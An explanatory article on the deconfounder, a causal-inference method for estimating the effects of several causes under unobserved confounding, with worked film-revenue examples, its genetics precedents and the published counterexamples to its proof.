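# The deconfounder: causal inference with unobserved confounders, and its use in fair prediction

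## Confounding, and why several causes may reveal it

The deconfounder is a statistical method for estimating how several causes affect one outcome when some of the variables that distort the comparison are unmeasured. Yixin Wang and David Blei of Columbia University proposed it in a 2018 preprint. It belongs to causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen to an outcome if someone changed something, rather than with which things tend to occur together. The method is meant for observational data, which are collected without an experimenter assigning anything at random. Researchers have since used the same idea to limit the influence of characteristics such as race or insurance status on predictions.

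*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019), the journal version of the preprint, introduces the problem with a film producer who has the cast and revenue of past films and wants to know how much each actor adds to revenue. Comparing the average revenue of films with and without a given actor can mislead her because of genre. Action films draw on a certain set of actors and tend to earn more than comedies, so an actor who works mostly in action films will seem to raise revenue even if his presence has no effect on it. Genre is a **confounder**, a variable that affects both a cause (who is in the cast) and the outcome (revenue), and so makes the two correlate even without a causal effect.

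### Potential outcomes and the adjustment formula

Write a cast as a list a = (a₁, …, aₘ), where aⱼ is 1 if actor j is in the film and 0 if not. For every possible cast, each film has a **potential outcome** Y(a), the revenue it would have made with that cast. For example, one potential outcome of *Star Wars* is its revenue with Robert Redford in place of Harrison Ford. The producer sees only the potential outcome for each film's actual cast, and the rest are missing data, so she cannot in general learn an actor's effect on a single film. She can hope to learn E[Y(a)], the average revenue if every film had cast a. The effect of changing the cast is the difference between two such averages.

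The notation Y(a) assumes that one film's cast does not affect another film's revenue, which is doubtful for two films that open on the same weekend. It also assumes that each cause comes in a single version, but the producer's table records both a leading role and a cameo as 1. Statisticians call these two requirements the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), and the deconfounder still requires it.

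The naive comparison uses E[Y | A=a], the average revenue Y of films whose actual cast A was a. This would equal E[Y(a)] if studios cast by lottery, because films with and without an actor would then be alike on average in everything else. Studios do not cast by lottery, so the comparison can be wrong. The following invented figures, for 100 films and one actor, show how large the error can be.

| Genre | Films with the actor | Their average revenue | Films without the actor | Their average revenue |
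|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 30 | $110 million | 10 | $100 million |
| Comedy | 10 | $50 million | 50 | $40 million |
| All films | 40 | $95 million | 60 | $50 million |

From the bottom row, the actor seems to add $45 million to a film's earnings. Within each genre, films with him earn only $10 million more than films without him. The other $35 million arises because three quarters of his films are action films, compared with one sixth of the films without him.

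If the table has a column for genre, the producer can remove this bias with the adjustment formula:

E[Y(a)] = E[ E[Y | A=a, X] ]

X stands for the recorded confounders, in this case genre. The inner average is the average revenue of films in one genre with cast a. The outer average weights each genre by its share of all films, rather than its share of the actor's films. Action films make up 40 percent of all films, so the average revenue with the actor in every film is 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 50 = $74 million. Without him it is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = $64 million. The difference, $10 million, is the actor's effect on revenue if genre is the only confounder.

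The formula follows in three steps. First, E[Y(a)] is the average of E[Y(a) | X] over the genres, which is true of any average. Second, E[Y(a) | X] equals E[Y(a) | A=a, X] if, within each genre, films that had cast a do not differ in potential revenue from films that did not. Third, for films that had cast a, Y(a) is the revenue Y in the table.

The second step needs two conditions. **Ignorability** is the condition that, given X, the causes are independent of the potential outcomes, written A ⟂ Y(a) | X for every a. In the example, this means that among films of one genre, the casting gives no clue to how much a film would have earned with any particular cast. Casting and actual revenue can still be related, and will be whenever actors have an effect. **Overlap**, also called positivity, is the condition that every combination of causes is possible at every value of the confounder. If the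 actor were in all 40 action films, the formula would need an average over action films without him, and there would be none. Overlap is harder to satisfy when there are more causes, since twenty actors already allow more than a million casts.

A causal quantity is **identified** when such conditions let an analyst write it in terms of the distribution of the observed data alone. If an effect is not identified, more than one value remains possible even with data on an unlimited number of films.

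The choice of X also needs care, because adjusting for the wrong variable can create bias. A **mediator** is a variable on the path from a cause to the outcome. If a star leads more cinemas to show a film, the number of cinemas is a mediator, and comparing films shown in equal numbers of cinemas leaves out part of the star's effect. A **collider** is a variable that two or more other variables affect. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give an example from dentistry. Poor plaque control and a faulty immune response can both lead to gum disease. Among patients with gum disease, those with clean teeth are therefore more likely to have the faulty immune response, even if the two causes are unrelated in the general population. An analyst who adjusts for gum disease would find this spurious association and might mistake it for an effect.

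### Why the data cannot test ignorability

Besides genre, Wang and Blei list the director, the writers, the language, the season of release and whether the film belongs to a series as possible confounders of film revenue. The producer can record as many of these as she likes, but she cannot verify from her data that she has recorded enough.

Two explanations fit the invented table equally well. The actor may add $10 million to the earnings of any film he joins. Or he may add nothing, but appear in films with larger budgets, which would have earned $10 million more than others of their genre even without him. A column for budgets would help tell these explanations apart, but the same doubt would then arise about the next variable missing from the table.

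Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, imagine a study of heart transplants among twenty Greek gods and list both potential outcomes for each god. The full list lets the reader check ignorability, which the book calls exchangeability. It fails, because 7 of the 13 treated gods would have died without a transplant, compared with only 3 of the 7 untreated gods. A real study could not include the figure for the treated gods, because nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, make the more general point that ignorability is compatible with any distribution of observed data, so those data alone cannot count for or against it. Wang and Blei do not dispute this. They call the assumption "a leap of faith" for many applied problems, and they offer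 the deconfounder as a way to assume less.

### The traces of a shared confounder

The deconfounder starts from the idea that the producer has many causes to study at once, and that a hidden variable affecting many of them leaves correlations among them. Suppose the invented films have a second actor with the same habits as the first. He is in three quarters of the action films and one sixth of the comedies, and within each genre the two actors are cast independently. Each is in 40 of the 100 films. If their casting were unrelated overall, they would appear together in about 16 films, but they appear together in about 24. Genre accounts for the extra eight, which the producer can count without a column for genre.

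She can also infer each film's genre from its cast. Action films make up 40 percent of all films, 75 percent of those with the first actor, 93 percent of those with both actors, and 98 percent of those with a third actor of the same kind as well. These figures assume that she knows the casting rates, which a real producer would have to estimate from the same casts. Even so, the more causes a hidden variable affects, the more precisely their pattern can reveal its value. The deconfounder fits a statistical model to this pattern, infers a stand-in for the hidden variable in each film, and uses it in place of X in the adjustment formula. The method needs several causes because with only one there is no pattern to fit.

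The structure in the film example is common. In *Multiple Causes*, another paper from 2019, Wang and Blei consider the effect of different foods on body fat. People's lifestyles affect what they eat, and also affect their body fat in other ways. No survey could measure lifestyle completely. But because it affects how much people eat of many foods, it should show up in the combinations of foods they eat.

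Such correlations may not come from a hidden confounder. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, point out that the choice of Sean Connery for James Bond may have influenced the choice of Bernard Lee for M, Bond's superior. One cause would then affect another, and the two actors would appear together even without a confounder. A shared influence also need not be a confounder. Two actors with the same agent may often work together for reasons that do not affect revenue. The casts alone cannot distinguish the agent's influence from that of genre, because they contain no information about revenue.

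### Multi-cause and single-cause confounders

The intuition applies only to a **multi-cause confounder**, which affects two or more of the observed causes. A **single-cause confounder** affects just one. For example, an actor with a good eye for scripts may join films that would have done well without him. If script quality influences no other actor's choices, it biases the estimate of his effect but creates no correlation between his appearances and anyone else's, so the deconfounder cannot detect it. Wang and Blei therefore assume that the analyst has measured every single-cause confounder. They consider this weaker than the usual assumption that the analyst has measured every confounder, but it is equally untestable.

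Whether a confounder is single-cause or multi-cause depends partly on which causes the data set includes. Wang and Blei give the example of a famous director who has access to a circle of capable actors and tends to make profitable films. The director's reputation is a multi-cause confounder if the data include several of these actors, but a single-cause confounder, which the method misses, if they include only one. Wang and Blei therefore find the assumption more plausible when there are very many causes. A confounder that affects the genome will probably affect more than one of 100,000 measured genetic variants. By contrast, in a neuroscience experiment that records only a handful of neurons, a confounder might well affect many neurons in the brain but only one of those recorded. Where the assumption looks doubtful, they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the estimates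 would move if a single-cause confounder of a given strength existed.

The distinction is less firm than these examples suggest. Imai and Jiang observe that an analyst can bundle several single-cause confounders into one multi-cause confounder with several components, or split a multi-cause confounder into single-cause parts. Telling the two apart requires knowing the causal relations among unobserved variables. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, responded with a stricter definition that builds on a suggestion from Imai and Jiang. The relevant hidden variable must contain just enough information to make the causes independent of one another. This excludes any component that concerns only one cause, so single-cause confounders can no longer be bundled into a multi-cause one. The definition makes the assumption precise, but an analyst still has to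 judge whether it holds. Wang and Blei add that researchers who use the method should also try to measure confounders.

### The precedent in genetics

Geneticists were already doing something very similar in genome-wide association studies, which compare hundreds of thousands of genetic variants between people with and without a disease, or across people with different values of a trait such as height. Ancestry is the classic confounder in these studies because populations differ in how common many variants are, and may also differ in the trait for reasons unrelated to those variants. A variant that is merely more common in a taller population will then appear to make people tall.

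In *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*, Price, Patterson and colleagues (2006) dealt with this by inferring ancestry from the variants themselves. Their method first computes the principal components of the genetic data, the few axes along which people's genomes vary most. In Europeans, for instance, one axis may run from the northwest of the continent to the southeast. The method then uses each person's position on these axes to predict each variant and the trait, and subtracts these predictions from the actual values. Finally, it tests whether what remains of each variant correlates with what remains of the trait.

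They tried this on simulated studies of 500 patients and 500 healthy people from two populations, with more of the patients coming from the first. Some variants had no effect on the disease but were far more common in one population than in the other. Without correction, the standard test declared 85 percent of these variants significant. After the adjustment the figure was 0.01 percent, the rate expected by chance at the threshold they used. The test still found 49 percent of the variants that did cause the disease, down from 51 percent. With fewer than 5,000 variants, however, the inferred axis was not accurate enough to correct fully for the most unevenly distributed ones.

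Price and colleagues also looked in 488 European Americans for variants associated with the ability to digest milk as an adult, the frequency of which varies across Europe. Four variants on other chromosomes than the one with the responsible gene appeared to be associated with this ability, but none remained significant after the adjustment.

Wang and Blei interpret this procedure, along with several others from genetics, as an instance of the deconfounder. They generalized it so that principal components are one choice among many models of the causes, and the causes can be drugs or actors as well as genetic variants. They also added a theory meant to justify the practice, which started the disagreement. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the adjustment can work in genetics, because ancestry is a structure common to all the variants and to the trait and so can be learned from the variants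 alone, but they do not accept that correlation among causes is enough in general.

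## How the deconfounder works, step by step

The deconfounder starts from a table with one row per unit, which may be a film, a patient or a person in a genetic study. The table has one column for each cause and one for the outcome. The analyst then works through five steps:

1. Choose a factor model of the causes and fit it, without using the outcome.
2. Check the fitted model on causes held back from the fitting, and return to step 1 if it fails.
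3. Use the model to infer the value of a hidden variable for each unit. This value is the **substitute confounder**.
4. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the causes and the substitute confounder.
5. Predict the outcome of every unit under the same combination of causes, keeping each unit's own substitute confounder, and average the predictions.

The first three steps replace measuring genre, and the last two apply the adjustment formula with the substitute confounder in place of genre.

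### Choosing and fitting a factor model

In a **factor model**, each unit has a hidden variable Z, and the causes are independent of one another once Z is given:

p(a₁, …, aₘ | z) = p(a₁ | z) × … × p(aₘ | z)

Genre plays this role in the invented film data, because within a genre the casting of one actor is unrelated to that of the other. Z may also consist of several numbers. Each cause j has its own weights θⱼ, which describe how the cause depends on Z and are the same for all units. Fitting the model means estimating these weights from the table.

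The choice of model depends partly on the kind of data. For causes measured on a continuous scale, such as doses, a common choice is probabilistic principal component analysis. With K hidden numbers per unit, the model is:

Zₖ ~ Normal(0, λ²) for k = 1, …, K

Aⱼ | Z = z ~ Normal(z·θⱼ, σ²) for j = 1, …, m

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and z·θⱼ is the weighted sum z₁θⱼ₁ + z₂θⱼ₂ + … of the hidden numbers. Each cause is therefore this sum plus noise of variance σ². Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999), showed that the best-fitting weights come from the leading principal components of the data. Geneticists had used these same components to infer ancestry, and this model gives them a probabilistic basis.

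For counts, such as the number of times a patient received each drug, the analyst can use Poisson factorization:

Zₖ ~ Gamma(α₀, α₁) for k = 1, …, K

Aⱼ | Z = z ~ Poisson(z·θⱼ) for j = 1, …, m

The Poisson distribution produces whole numbers from zero up, with an average of z·θⱼ. The gamma distribution produces only positive numbers, and the weights are also positive, so a hidden factor can only raise the expected count of a cause.

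A deep exponential family has several layers of hidden variables. The model first draws values for the top layer, then passes weighted sums of them through a fixed function to set the distributions of the variables in the next layer. It repeats this down to the causes. Each distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes the normal, gamma and Poisson distributions. The layers resemble those of a neural network and allow more complex patterns than a single weighted sum.

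Wang and Blei assume only that the fitted model reproduces the joint distribution of the causes, not that Z corresponds to anything in the world. For this reason, they also allow approximate methods of fitting.

If several models pass the check, Wang and Blei recommend the one with the lowest capacity, which in practice often means the fewest hidden dimensions. In *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a flexible model can go wrong. It may store so much detail in Z that Z nearly determines the causes. Films with the same Z would then all have the same cast, which destroys overlap because there are no films left to compare. Or a hidden factor may describe only one cause, so that it captures nothing that the causes share. Their remedy is a prior that pulls weights towards zero unless the data support them. They want every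 active factor to affect at least two causes, with no single cause dominating it.

If patients in the data always receive paracetamol and ibuprofen together, no method can separate the two drugs' effects, so Wang and Blei suggest merging them into one cause when preparing the table. They also advise against using the deconfounder when the causes affect one another, as successive values in a time series do.

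### Checking the model on held-out causes

The **predictive check** tests whether the fitted model reproduces the way causes occur together. For each unit, the analyst hides a random selection of the causes and fits the model to the rest. In the film data, she might hide whether each of four actors appeared in a given film. She then works out the probable values of that film's Z from the remaining entries and simulates many replacements for the four hidden ones. If the model is good, the real entries should look like the simulated ones.

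Wang and Blei compare them by their expected log probability:

t(a_held) = E[ log p(a_held | Z) | a_obs ]

Here a_held stands for the hidden entries and a_obs for the visible ones. The quantity t is high when the model makes the hidden entries likely. The predictive score is the probability that a simulated set of entries, a_rep, has a lower value of t than the real set:

predictive score = P( t(a_rep) < t(a_held) )

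If the model is right, the real entries are one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated ones. About half of the simulations should then be less probable than the real entries, so a score of about 0.5 is ideal. A score near 0 means that almost every simulation is more probable than the real data, so the data contain combinations that are very unlikely under the model. A score near 1 would also be suspicious, because the model may assume too much noise, which would put the real entries closer to its predictions than nearly all the simulated ones.

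Wang and Blei accept a model if its score exceeds 0.1. They call this threshold a "subjective design choice" and say that models above it often gave satisfactory causal estimates in their studies. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart found in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) that the check did not reliably identify when the deconfounder works.

The analyst holds out some causes because a model tends to look better on the entries used to fit it than on new ones, so a check on the same entries would be too lenient. Holding out causes also tests how well the model accounts for the dependence among them, since the analyst has to use Z to predict a unit's held-out causes from its other causes. Imai and Jiang describe a related diagnostic that tests whether each cause is independent of the others given the substitute confounder. A failure may mean that the model has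 missed a shared confounder, but it may also mean that one cause affects another or that the model has the wrong form. Neither test uses the outcome, so neither can establish that Z has captured the confounding.

### Inferring the substitute confounder

Once a model has passed, the analyst computes the expected value of the hidden variable for each unit i, given that unit's causes:

ẑᵢ = E[Zᵢ | Aᵢ = aᵢ]

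Raykov and colleagues explain that the analyst uses the data on all units to find the rule that turns causes into ẑ, then applies that rule to each unit separately.

For a small case that can be worked by hand, suppose Z is a single normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of m causes is a noisy measurement of Z, equal to Z plus independent normal noise of variance 1. This is probabilistic principal component analysis with one hidden variable and with every weight and both variances equal to 1.

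The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Before the analyst looks at any causes, the precision of Z is 1. Each cause adds another 1, for a total of m + 1. The expected value of Z is the average of its starting value, 0, and the m causes, all with equal weight:

ẑ = (a₁ + … + aₘ) / (m + 1), with variance 1 / (m + 1)

The general formula of Tipping and Bishop gives the same result when all weights and variances are 1.

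For a unit with causes 2, 1 and 3, the sum is 6, so ẑ is 6/4 = 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The plain average of the causes is 2. The inferred value is lower because values of Z near 0 are more common than large ones, so part of the high average is probably noise. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the true Z probably lies between roughly 0.5 and 2.5. With 99 causes, the variance falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.1. Many causes can thus reveal a hidden variable. Wang and Blei note that Z becomes almost a fixed function of the causes when there are many of them and Z has few dimensions. In practice, the number of units must also be large, because the analyst has to estimate the weights too.

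The same unit can illustrate the predictive check. Suppose the analyst hides the third cause, whose value is 3. From the other two, 2 and 1, she infers that Z has mean (2 + 1)/3 = 1 and variance 1/3. She then predicts that the third cause has mean 1 and variance 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. Only about 8 percent of values simulated from this distribution lie further from 1 than 3 does, so the predictive score is 0.08. A hidden value of 1.8 would have given a score of about 0.5. One low score is weak evidence against the model, since even a correct model would give about one unit in twelve a score of 0.08 or less. Low scores for a large share of units would be a sign that the model does not fit the data.

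The model can also run in the other direction, from the substitute confounder back to the causes. The **reconstructed causes** are the values that it predicts from ẑ:

â(ẑ) = E[A | Z = ẑ]

In the example, all three reconstructed causes are 1.5, because every weight is 1. The actual causes differ from them by 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and the shared variable does not explain these differences.

### Fitting the outcome model

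The outcome enters the procedure in the fourth step. Wang and Blei use two linear models of the average outcome. One includes the substitute confounder itself:

f(a, z) = β·a + γ·z

The other includes the reconstructed causes:

f(a, z) = β·a + γ·â(z)

In both models, βⱼ estimates how much the average outcome changes when cause j rises by one unit and the other causes stay the same. Without the γ term, either model would be a **naive regression**, which regresses the outcome on all the causes without adjusting for hidden confounders.

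The second form is related to an older technique, adjustment for the propensity score. The propensity score is the probability that a unit receives a treatment given its confounders, and when a cause is either present or absent, its reconstructed value is a probability of this kind. If an actor appears in three quarters of action films, his reconstructed value for an action film is 0.75, whether or not he is in it.

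The outcome model doesn't have to be linear. Wang and Blei mention random forests and other flexible methods, and they recommend checking the model on held-out outcomes. They also allow measured covariates, provided none is a mediator. The model should include measured single-cause confounders, because the substitute confounder cannot replace them. Measured variables that affect several causes are in principle unnecessary, and including them can make the estimates less precise.

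Grimmer and colleagues point out that in linear models, principal component analysis makes the substitute confounder a weighted sum of the causes, so a regression on both the causes and the substitute has no unique solution. In the worked example with three causes, ẑ is always (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/4. A model in which each cause has an effect of 1 and ẑ has none therefore makes the same prediction, a₁ + a₂ + a₃, as a model in which the causes have no effect and ẑ has a coefficient of 4. The data cannot distinguish an outcome due entirely to the causes from one due entirely to confounding.

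Grimmer and colleagues identify three ways in which users of the method get round this:

- **A penalty on large coefficients.** Among models that fit equally well, the analyst takes the one with the smallest squared coefficients. In the example, a very light penalty gives each cause an effect of about 0.84 and ẑ a coefficient of about 0.63. The penalty determines this division, since the data fit every such division equally well.
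- **Random draws of the substitute confounder.** The analyst replaces ẑ with values drawn from the distribution of Z given the causes. The random variation in the draws means that they are no longer an exact weighted sum of the causes.
- **A subset of the causes.** The analyst regresses the outcome on ẑ and only some of the causes. If she leaves out enough of them, the remaining causes no longer determine ẑ exactly.

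If the factor model is nonlinear, the regression may have a unique solution even without these devices. But the substitute confounder is still computed entirely from the causes, so separating their effects depends on the shape of the functions the analyst chose.

### Averaging over units

To estimate the average outcome if every unit had the causes a, the analyst inserts a into the outcome model for each of the n units, together with that unit's own substitute confounder, and averages:

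E[Y(a)] ≈ (1/n) × [ f(a, ẑ₁) + … + f(a, ẑₙ) ]

This is the outer average of the adjustment formula, in which all units count equally, whatever causes they actually had.

The estimated effect of changing the causes from a to a′ is the difference between two such averages. In the linear models, the term with γ is the same in both averages and cancels, which leaves β·(a′ − a), so the analyst can read the effects from the coefficients. If the effect of a cause varies with Z, the terms do not cancel and she has to compute the averages.

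Some of the predictions are for combinations of causes and ẑ that never occur. In the worked example, a unit with ẑ = 1.5 has causes that add up to 6. But computing the average for a = (0, 0, 0) requires predicting that unit's outcome with all three causes set to zero and ẑ still at 1.5. The outcome model can produce a number, but no unit in the data could have had those values.

### Why the first stage leaves out the outcome

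Wang and Blei fit the factor model and the outcome model separately, although an analyst could fit them together and let the outcome help determine Z. They keep them separate for two reasons.

One reason to model the causes separately from the outcome is convenience. Fields such as genetics already have good models of the causes, and the analyst can fit these to any data set that records the causes, even if it doesn't record the outcome.

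The other reason to infer Z from the cast alone, without revenue, is to avoid adjusting for mediators, such as the number of cinemas that show a star's film. If revenue helped to determine Z, Z might partly reflect that number, and adjusting for Z would remove some of the star's real effect. Wang and Blei express this requirement on Z as p(z | a, y) = p(z | a), which means that once the causes are known, the outcome does not change what the model implies about Z. Ogburn and colleagues dispute whether this is enough to exclude every mediator.

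### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The substitute confounder, Z, is an estimate, so treating it as measured understates the uncertainty in the results. Wang and Blei therefore draw many values of Z for each unit from the distribution of Z given the unit's causes. They fit the outcome model once for each set of draws and pool the resulting estimates. The spread of the pooled estimates reflects uncertainty about both Z and the outcome model.

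In the worked example, most draws of Z for the unit with three causes would fall between 0.5 and 2.5, so the outcome model would use quite different values of Z from one round to the next. With 99 causes, most draws would fall within 0.2 of the inferred value. The pooled spread does not include errors that affect every draw in the same way, such as the bias from an unmeasured single-cause confounder.

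Adjusting for Z makes the estimated effects less precise, even when Z is known perfectly. Each cause in the example has a variance of 2, half from Z and half from noise. After adjusting for Z, the analyst can use only the variation from noise to estimate the cause's effect. Wang and Blei describe this as accepting more variance in exchange for less confounding bias. If the analyst had measured every confounder, both ordinary adjustment and the deconfounder would be unbiased under their assumptions, but the deconfounder would usually be less precise.

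### Genetic methods as versions of the procedure

Wang and Blei illustrate the full procedure with what they call a toy problem, a simulated genetic study of height with 5,000 people and 100,000 variants. Each variant is a count of 0, 1 or 2, so they fit a Poisson factorization with 50 hidden factors. After the model passes its check, they compute the reconstructed causes and regress height on these and the variants. They add a penalty on large coefficients because there are far more variants than people. The typical error in the estimated effects (the root mean squared error) was 0.412, compared with 0.496 for a regression without the reconstructed causes.

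The principal component adjustment of Price and colleagues follows the same steps. People's positions on the main genetic axes are the substitute confounder, and the values of a variant predicted from those positions are its reconstructed values. Regressing what remains of the trait on what remains of the variant after the adjustment gives the same coefficient as regressing the trait on the variant and the axes together, by a standard result about linear regression. Grimmer and colleagues class the method as a version of the deconfounder that uses a subset of the causes, because it tests one variant at a time.

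Linear mixed models, another common tool in genetics, can be interpreted similarly. They add a separate term for each person to the regression of the trait on the variants. These terms are correlated between people according to a kinship matrix, a table of genetic similarity that geneticists compute from the variants. People with similar genomes therefore get similar terms, which can account for differences in the trait due to ancestry. Wang and Blei argue that the terms are mathematically equivalent to hidden values inferred from a one-dimensional principal component model. Under this interpretation, the terms are a substitute confounder, but geneticists using this method don't write down a factor model of the variants, so they can't check whether it fits.

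Other genetic methods do use an explicit model of this kind. In a mixed-membership model, for example, the hidden variable is the share of a person's ancestry from each of several populations. Wang and Blei propose comparing these models with the same predictive check before using any of them to study a trait.

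## Does a good factor model capture shared confounders? The proof and the counterexamples

The deconfounder infers Z from the causes alone, but confounding also involves the outcome. To justify this, Wang and Blei claim that any variable that makes the causes independent of one another must contain every confounder that two or more of them share. They offered a proof in 2019. By April 2020 critics had published counterexamples, Wang and Blei had restated their assumptions, and the critics had accepted that the new assumptions were enough to make Z account for the confounding.

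### The argument by contradiction

Suppose the film producer has found a variable Z such that, among films with the same value of Z, the appearances of different actors are independent. Suppose also that Z misses a multi-cause confounder, such as the budget. Expensive films can afford more stars, and they also earn more. Among films with the same Z, the expensive ones would tend to have several of the stars and the cheap ones none, so the stars' appearances would be correlated. This contradicts the assumption that the appearances are independent given Z, so Z cannot have missed such a confounder.

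Wang and Blei call this result "the blessing of multiple causes". The argument does not depend on how the budget affects revenue, because the budget's effect on casting is enough to produce the contradiction. The argument does not rule out single-cause confounders, because these create no correlation among the causes.

The step from a shared influence to a correlation relies on d-separation, a rule that guarantees two variables are independent if a graph of arrows between variables has no open path connecting them. If there is an open path, the variables are usually dependent, but two influences can cancel exactly, leaving them independent. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, **faithfulness**, under which variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Imai and Jiang point out that the deconfounder needs faithfulness, although Wang and Blei discuss only a set of independence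 conditions.

### Single ignorability and the four lemmas

The formal proof assumes that the analyst has measured every single-cause confounder. Wang and Blei call their first version of this assumption single ignorability:

Aⱼ ⟂ Y(a) | X, for each cause j

X stands for the measured covariates, as before. The condition concerns one cause at a time, while ordinary ignorability concerns all of them together.

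Taken literally, single ignorability excludes not only single-cause confounders but also the shared confounders that the deconfounder is supposed to handle. In the invented film data, suppose genre is the only confounder and the producer has not recorded it. If every film had included the first actor, the films he was actually in would have averaged $95 million and the others $60 million, because a larger share of his films are action films. His presence is therefore related to potential revenue, and single ignorability fails.

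In an appendix, Wang and Blei give a weaker condition that avoids this problem, and the journal version adopts it as the definition. For each cause j there must be some variable Vⱼ such that:

Aⱼ ⟂ Y(a) | X, Vⱼ

Aⱼ ⟂ (all the other causes) | Vⱼ

Vⱼ must also contain no more information than the second line needs. In the film data, genre can serve as Vⱼ for every actor.

The proof uses what Wang and Blei call the Kallenberg construction, after the author of a textbook on probability. It describes each cause as the result of a lottery. Imagine that a studio looks at a film's Z and then draws a random number Rⱼ between 0 and 1 for each actor. If Z is genre, the studio casts the first actor in an action film when R₁ is below 0.75, and in a comedy when R₁ is below one sixth. In general:

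Aⱼ = fⱼ(Z, Rⱼ), with (R₁, …, Rₘ) ⟂ (Z, Y(a))

The second part means that the random numbers, taken together, carry no information about Z or about potential revenue. Wang and Blei then state four lemmas:

- **Lemma 1:** the causes are ignorable given Z if and only if they have a Kallenberg construction from Z.
- **Lemma 2:** under single ignorability and some technical conditions, every factor model of the causes has a Kallenberg construction.
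- **Lemma 3:** every multi-cause confounder is a function of the substitute confounder.
- **Lemma 4:** no mediator is a function of the substitute confounder and the measured pre-treatment covariates.

The useful direction of Lemma 1 holds because, among films with the same Z, casting varies only with the random numbers, which are unrelated to potential revenue. Lemma 2 then links factor models to ignorability. Lemma 3 is the formal version of the argument by contradiction, and Wang and Blei use Lemma 4 to justify treating Z as if it came before the causes.

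Wang and Blei also prove that some factor model always fits the causes. For example, Z can be the complete list of causes. Once the whole cast is known, each actor's presence is fixed, and fixed quantities are trivially independent. They acknowledge that this choice of Z is useless for causal inference because it destroys overlap. But it shows that fitting the causes well is an easy requirement to meet, so the proof has to rely on more than a good fit.

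### Two prescriptions and a hidden prognosis

The clearest counterexample comes from Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. It has two causes, A₁ and A₂, and a variable W that stands for a potential outcome. Four combinations are equally likely:

| A₁ | A₂ | W | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
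| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

W is 1 exactly when the causes differ. The two causes behave like separate tosses of a fair coin, so they are independent of each other. Each is also independent of W. For instance, when A₁ is 0, W is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. But the two causes together determine W.

For Z, Ogburn and colleagues take a third coin toss, unrelated to everything else. The causes are independent given Z, as a factor model requires. The condition on single-cause confounders also holds, because each cause is independent of W and of the other cause without any adjustment, so a constant can serve as Vⱼ. Lemmas 1 and 2 therefore imply that the causes are ignorable given Z, but the two causes together determine W completely.

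In a medical version, two drugs have no effect, and half of a doctor's patients will recover anyway. The doctor can tell which patients these are, and she tosses a coin to choose which one of the two drugs to give each of them. For each of the other patients, she tosses a coin to choose between giving both drugs and giving neither. The records will show that everyone who took exactly one drug recovered and that nobody else did. An analyst would conclude that either drug is a cure on its own and that the two cancel each other out. Adjusting for Z would not change this conclusion. No check on the prescriptions alone could reveal the problem, because they look like independent tosses of two fair coins.

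The argument by contradiction fails in this example because faithfulness fails. The coin toss and the prognosis together affect both prescriptions and the outcome, so they are together a shared confounder, and by that argument the prescriptions should be correlated. But the coin makes the two prescriptions opposite for patients who will recover and matching for the rest. The two groups are equally large, so the correlations cancel.

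### The faulty steps in the proof

Ogburn and colleagues trace the mistake to two inferences. The first is from pairwise independence to joint independence, in Wang and Blei's proof of Lemma 2. For two causes, Wang and Blei write the joint probability of the random numbers and the potential outcome as a product, with p(r₂ | r₁, y) as one factor. They then replace this factor with p(r₂) because R₂ is independent of R₁ and of Y(a). But R₂ can be independent of each separately and still depend on the two together. In the medical example, the second prescription is unrelated to the first and unrelated to the prognosis, yet someone who knows both the first prescription and the prognosis can predict the second prescription without error.

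The other faulty inference substitutes one variable for another. The assumption guarantees that each cause is independent of the potential outcome given some variable, which Ogburn and colleagues call U. The conclusion is about Z, which the analyst chose because conditioning on it makes the causes independent of one another, and the assumption doesn't connect Z to U.

A second example shows that the proof would fail even if Z and U were the same. One hospital gives each of two drugs in a dose of 0 or 1, and another gives each in a dose of 0 or 2. Within each hospital, the four combinations of doses are equally likely, and W is again 1 when the doses differ. Across the two hospitals, the doses are correlated, because a dose of 2 of one drug rules out a dose of 1 of the other. The hospital is the hidden factor that explains this correlation. Given the hospital, each dose is independent of the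 other and of W, but the two doses together still determine W.

Ogburn and colleagues had offered another kind of counterexample in their 2019 comment, in which a shared confounder splits into independent parts. Suppose the severity of an illness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give the first drug to everyone above 0.5. They give the second to the sicker half of those who got the first drug (above 0.75) and the sicker half of those who didn't (between 0.25 and 0.5). Each of the four combinations of drugs then goes to a quarter of the patients, so the prescriptions are independent. A factor model would find no dependence to explain, even though severity affects both prescriptions and the outcome. Ogburn and colleagues call their example "pathological", though they expect counterexamples to be the rule.

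Imai and Jiang found a related gap in the condition with Vⱼ, which is supposed to exclude unmeasured single-cause confounders. Because the condition allows a different Vⱼ for each cause, Vⱼ can itself be a single-cause confounder. For example, suppose three unconnected actors each have their own skill at judging scripts, and Vⱼ is the skill of actor j. Given Vⱼ, actor j's appearances are unrelated to potential revenue and to the other actors' appearances, so both lines of the condition hold even though every confounder is single-cause and unmeasured. This example assumes that the requirement that Vⱼ be as small as possible applies to both lines together. In Wang and Blei's preprint, it applies only to the second line, which would exclude the example because the appearances of unconnected actors are independent without any Vⱼ. Either way, the formal condition did not clearly express the assumption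 it was named after.

### Whether the substitute can contain a mediator

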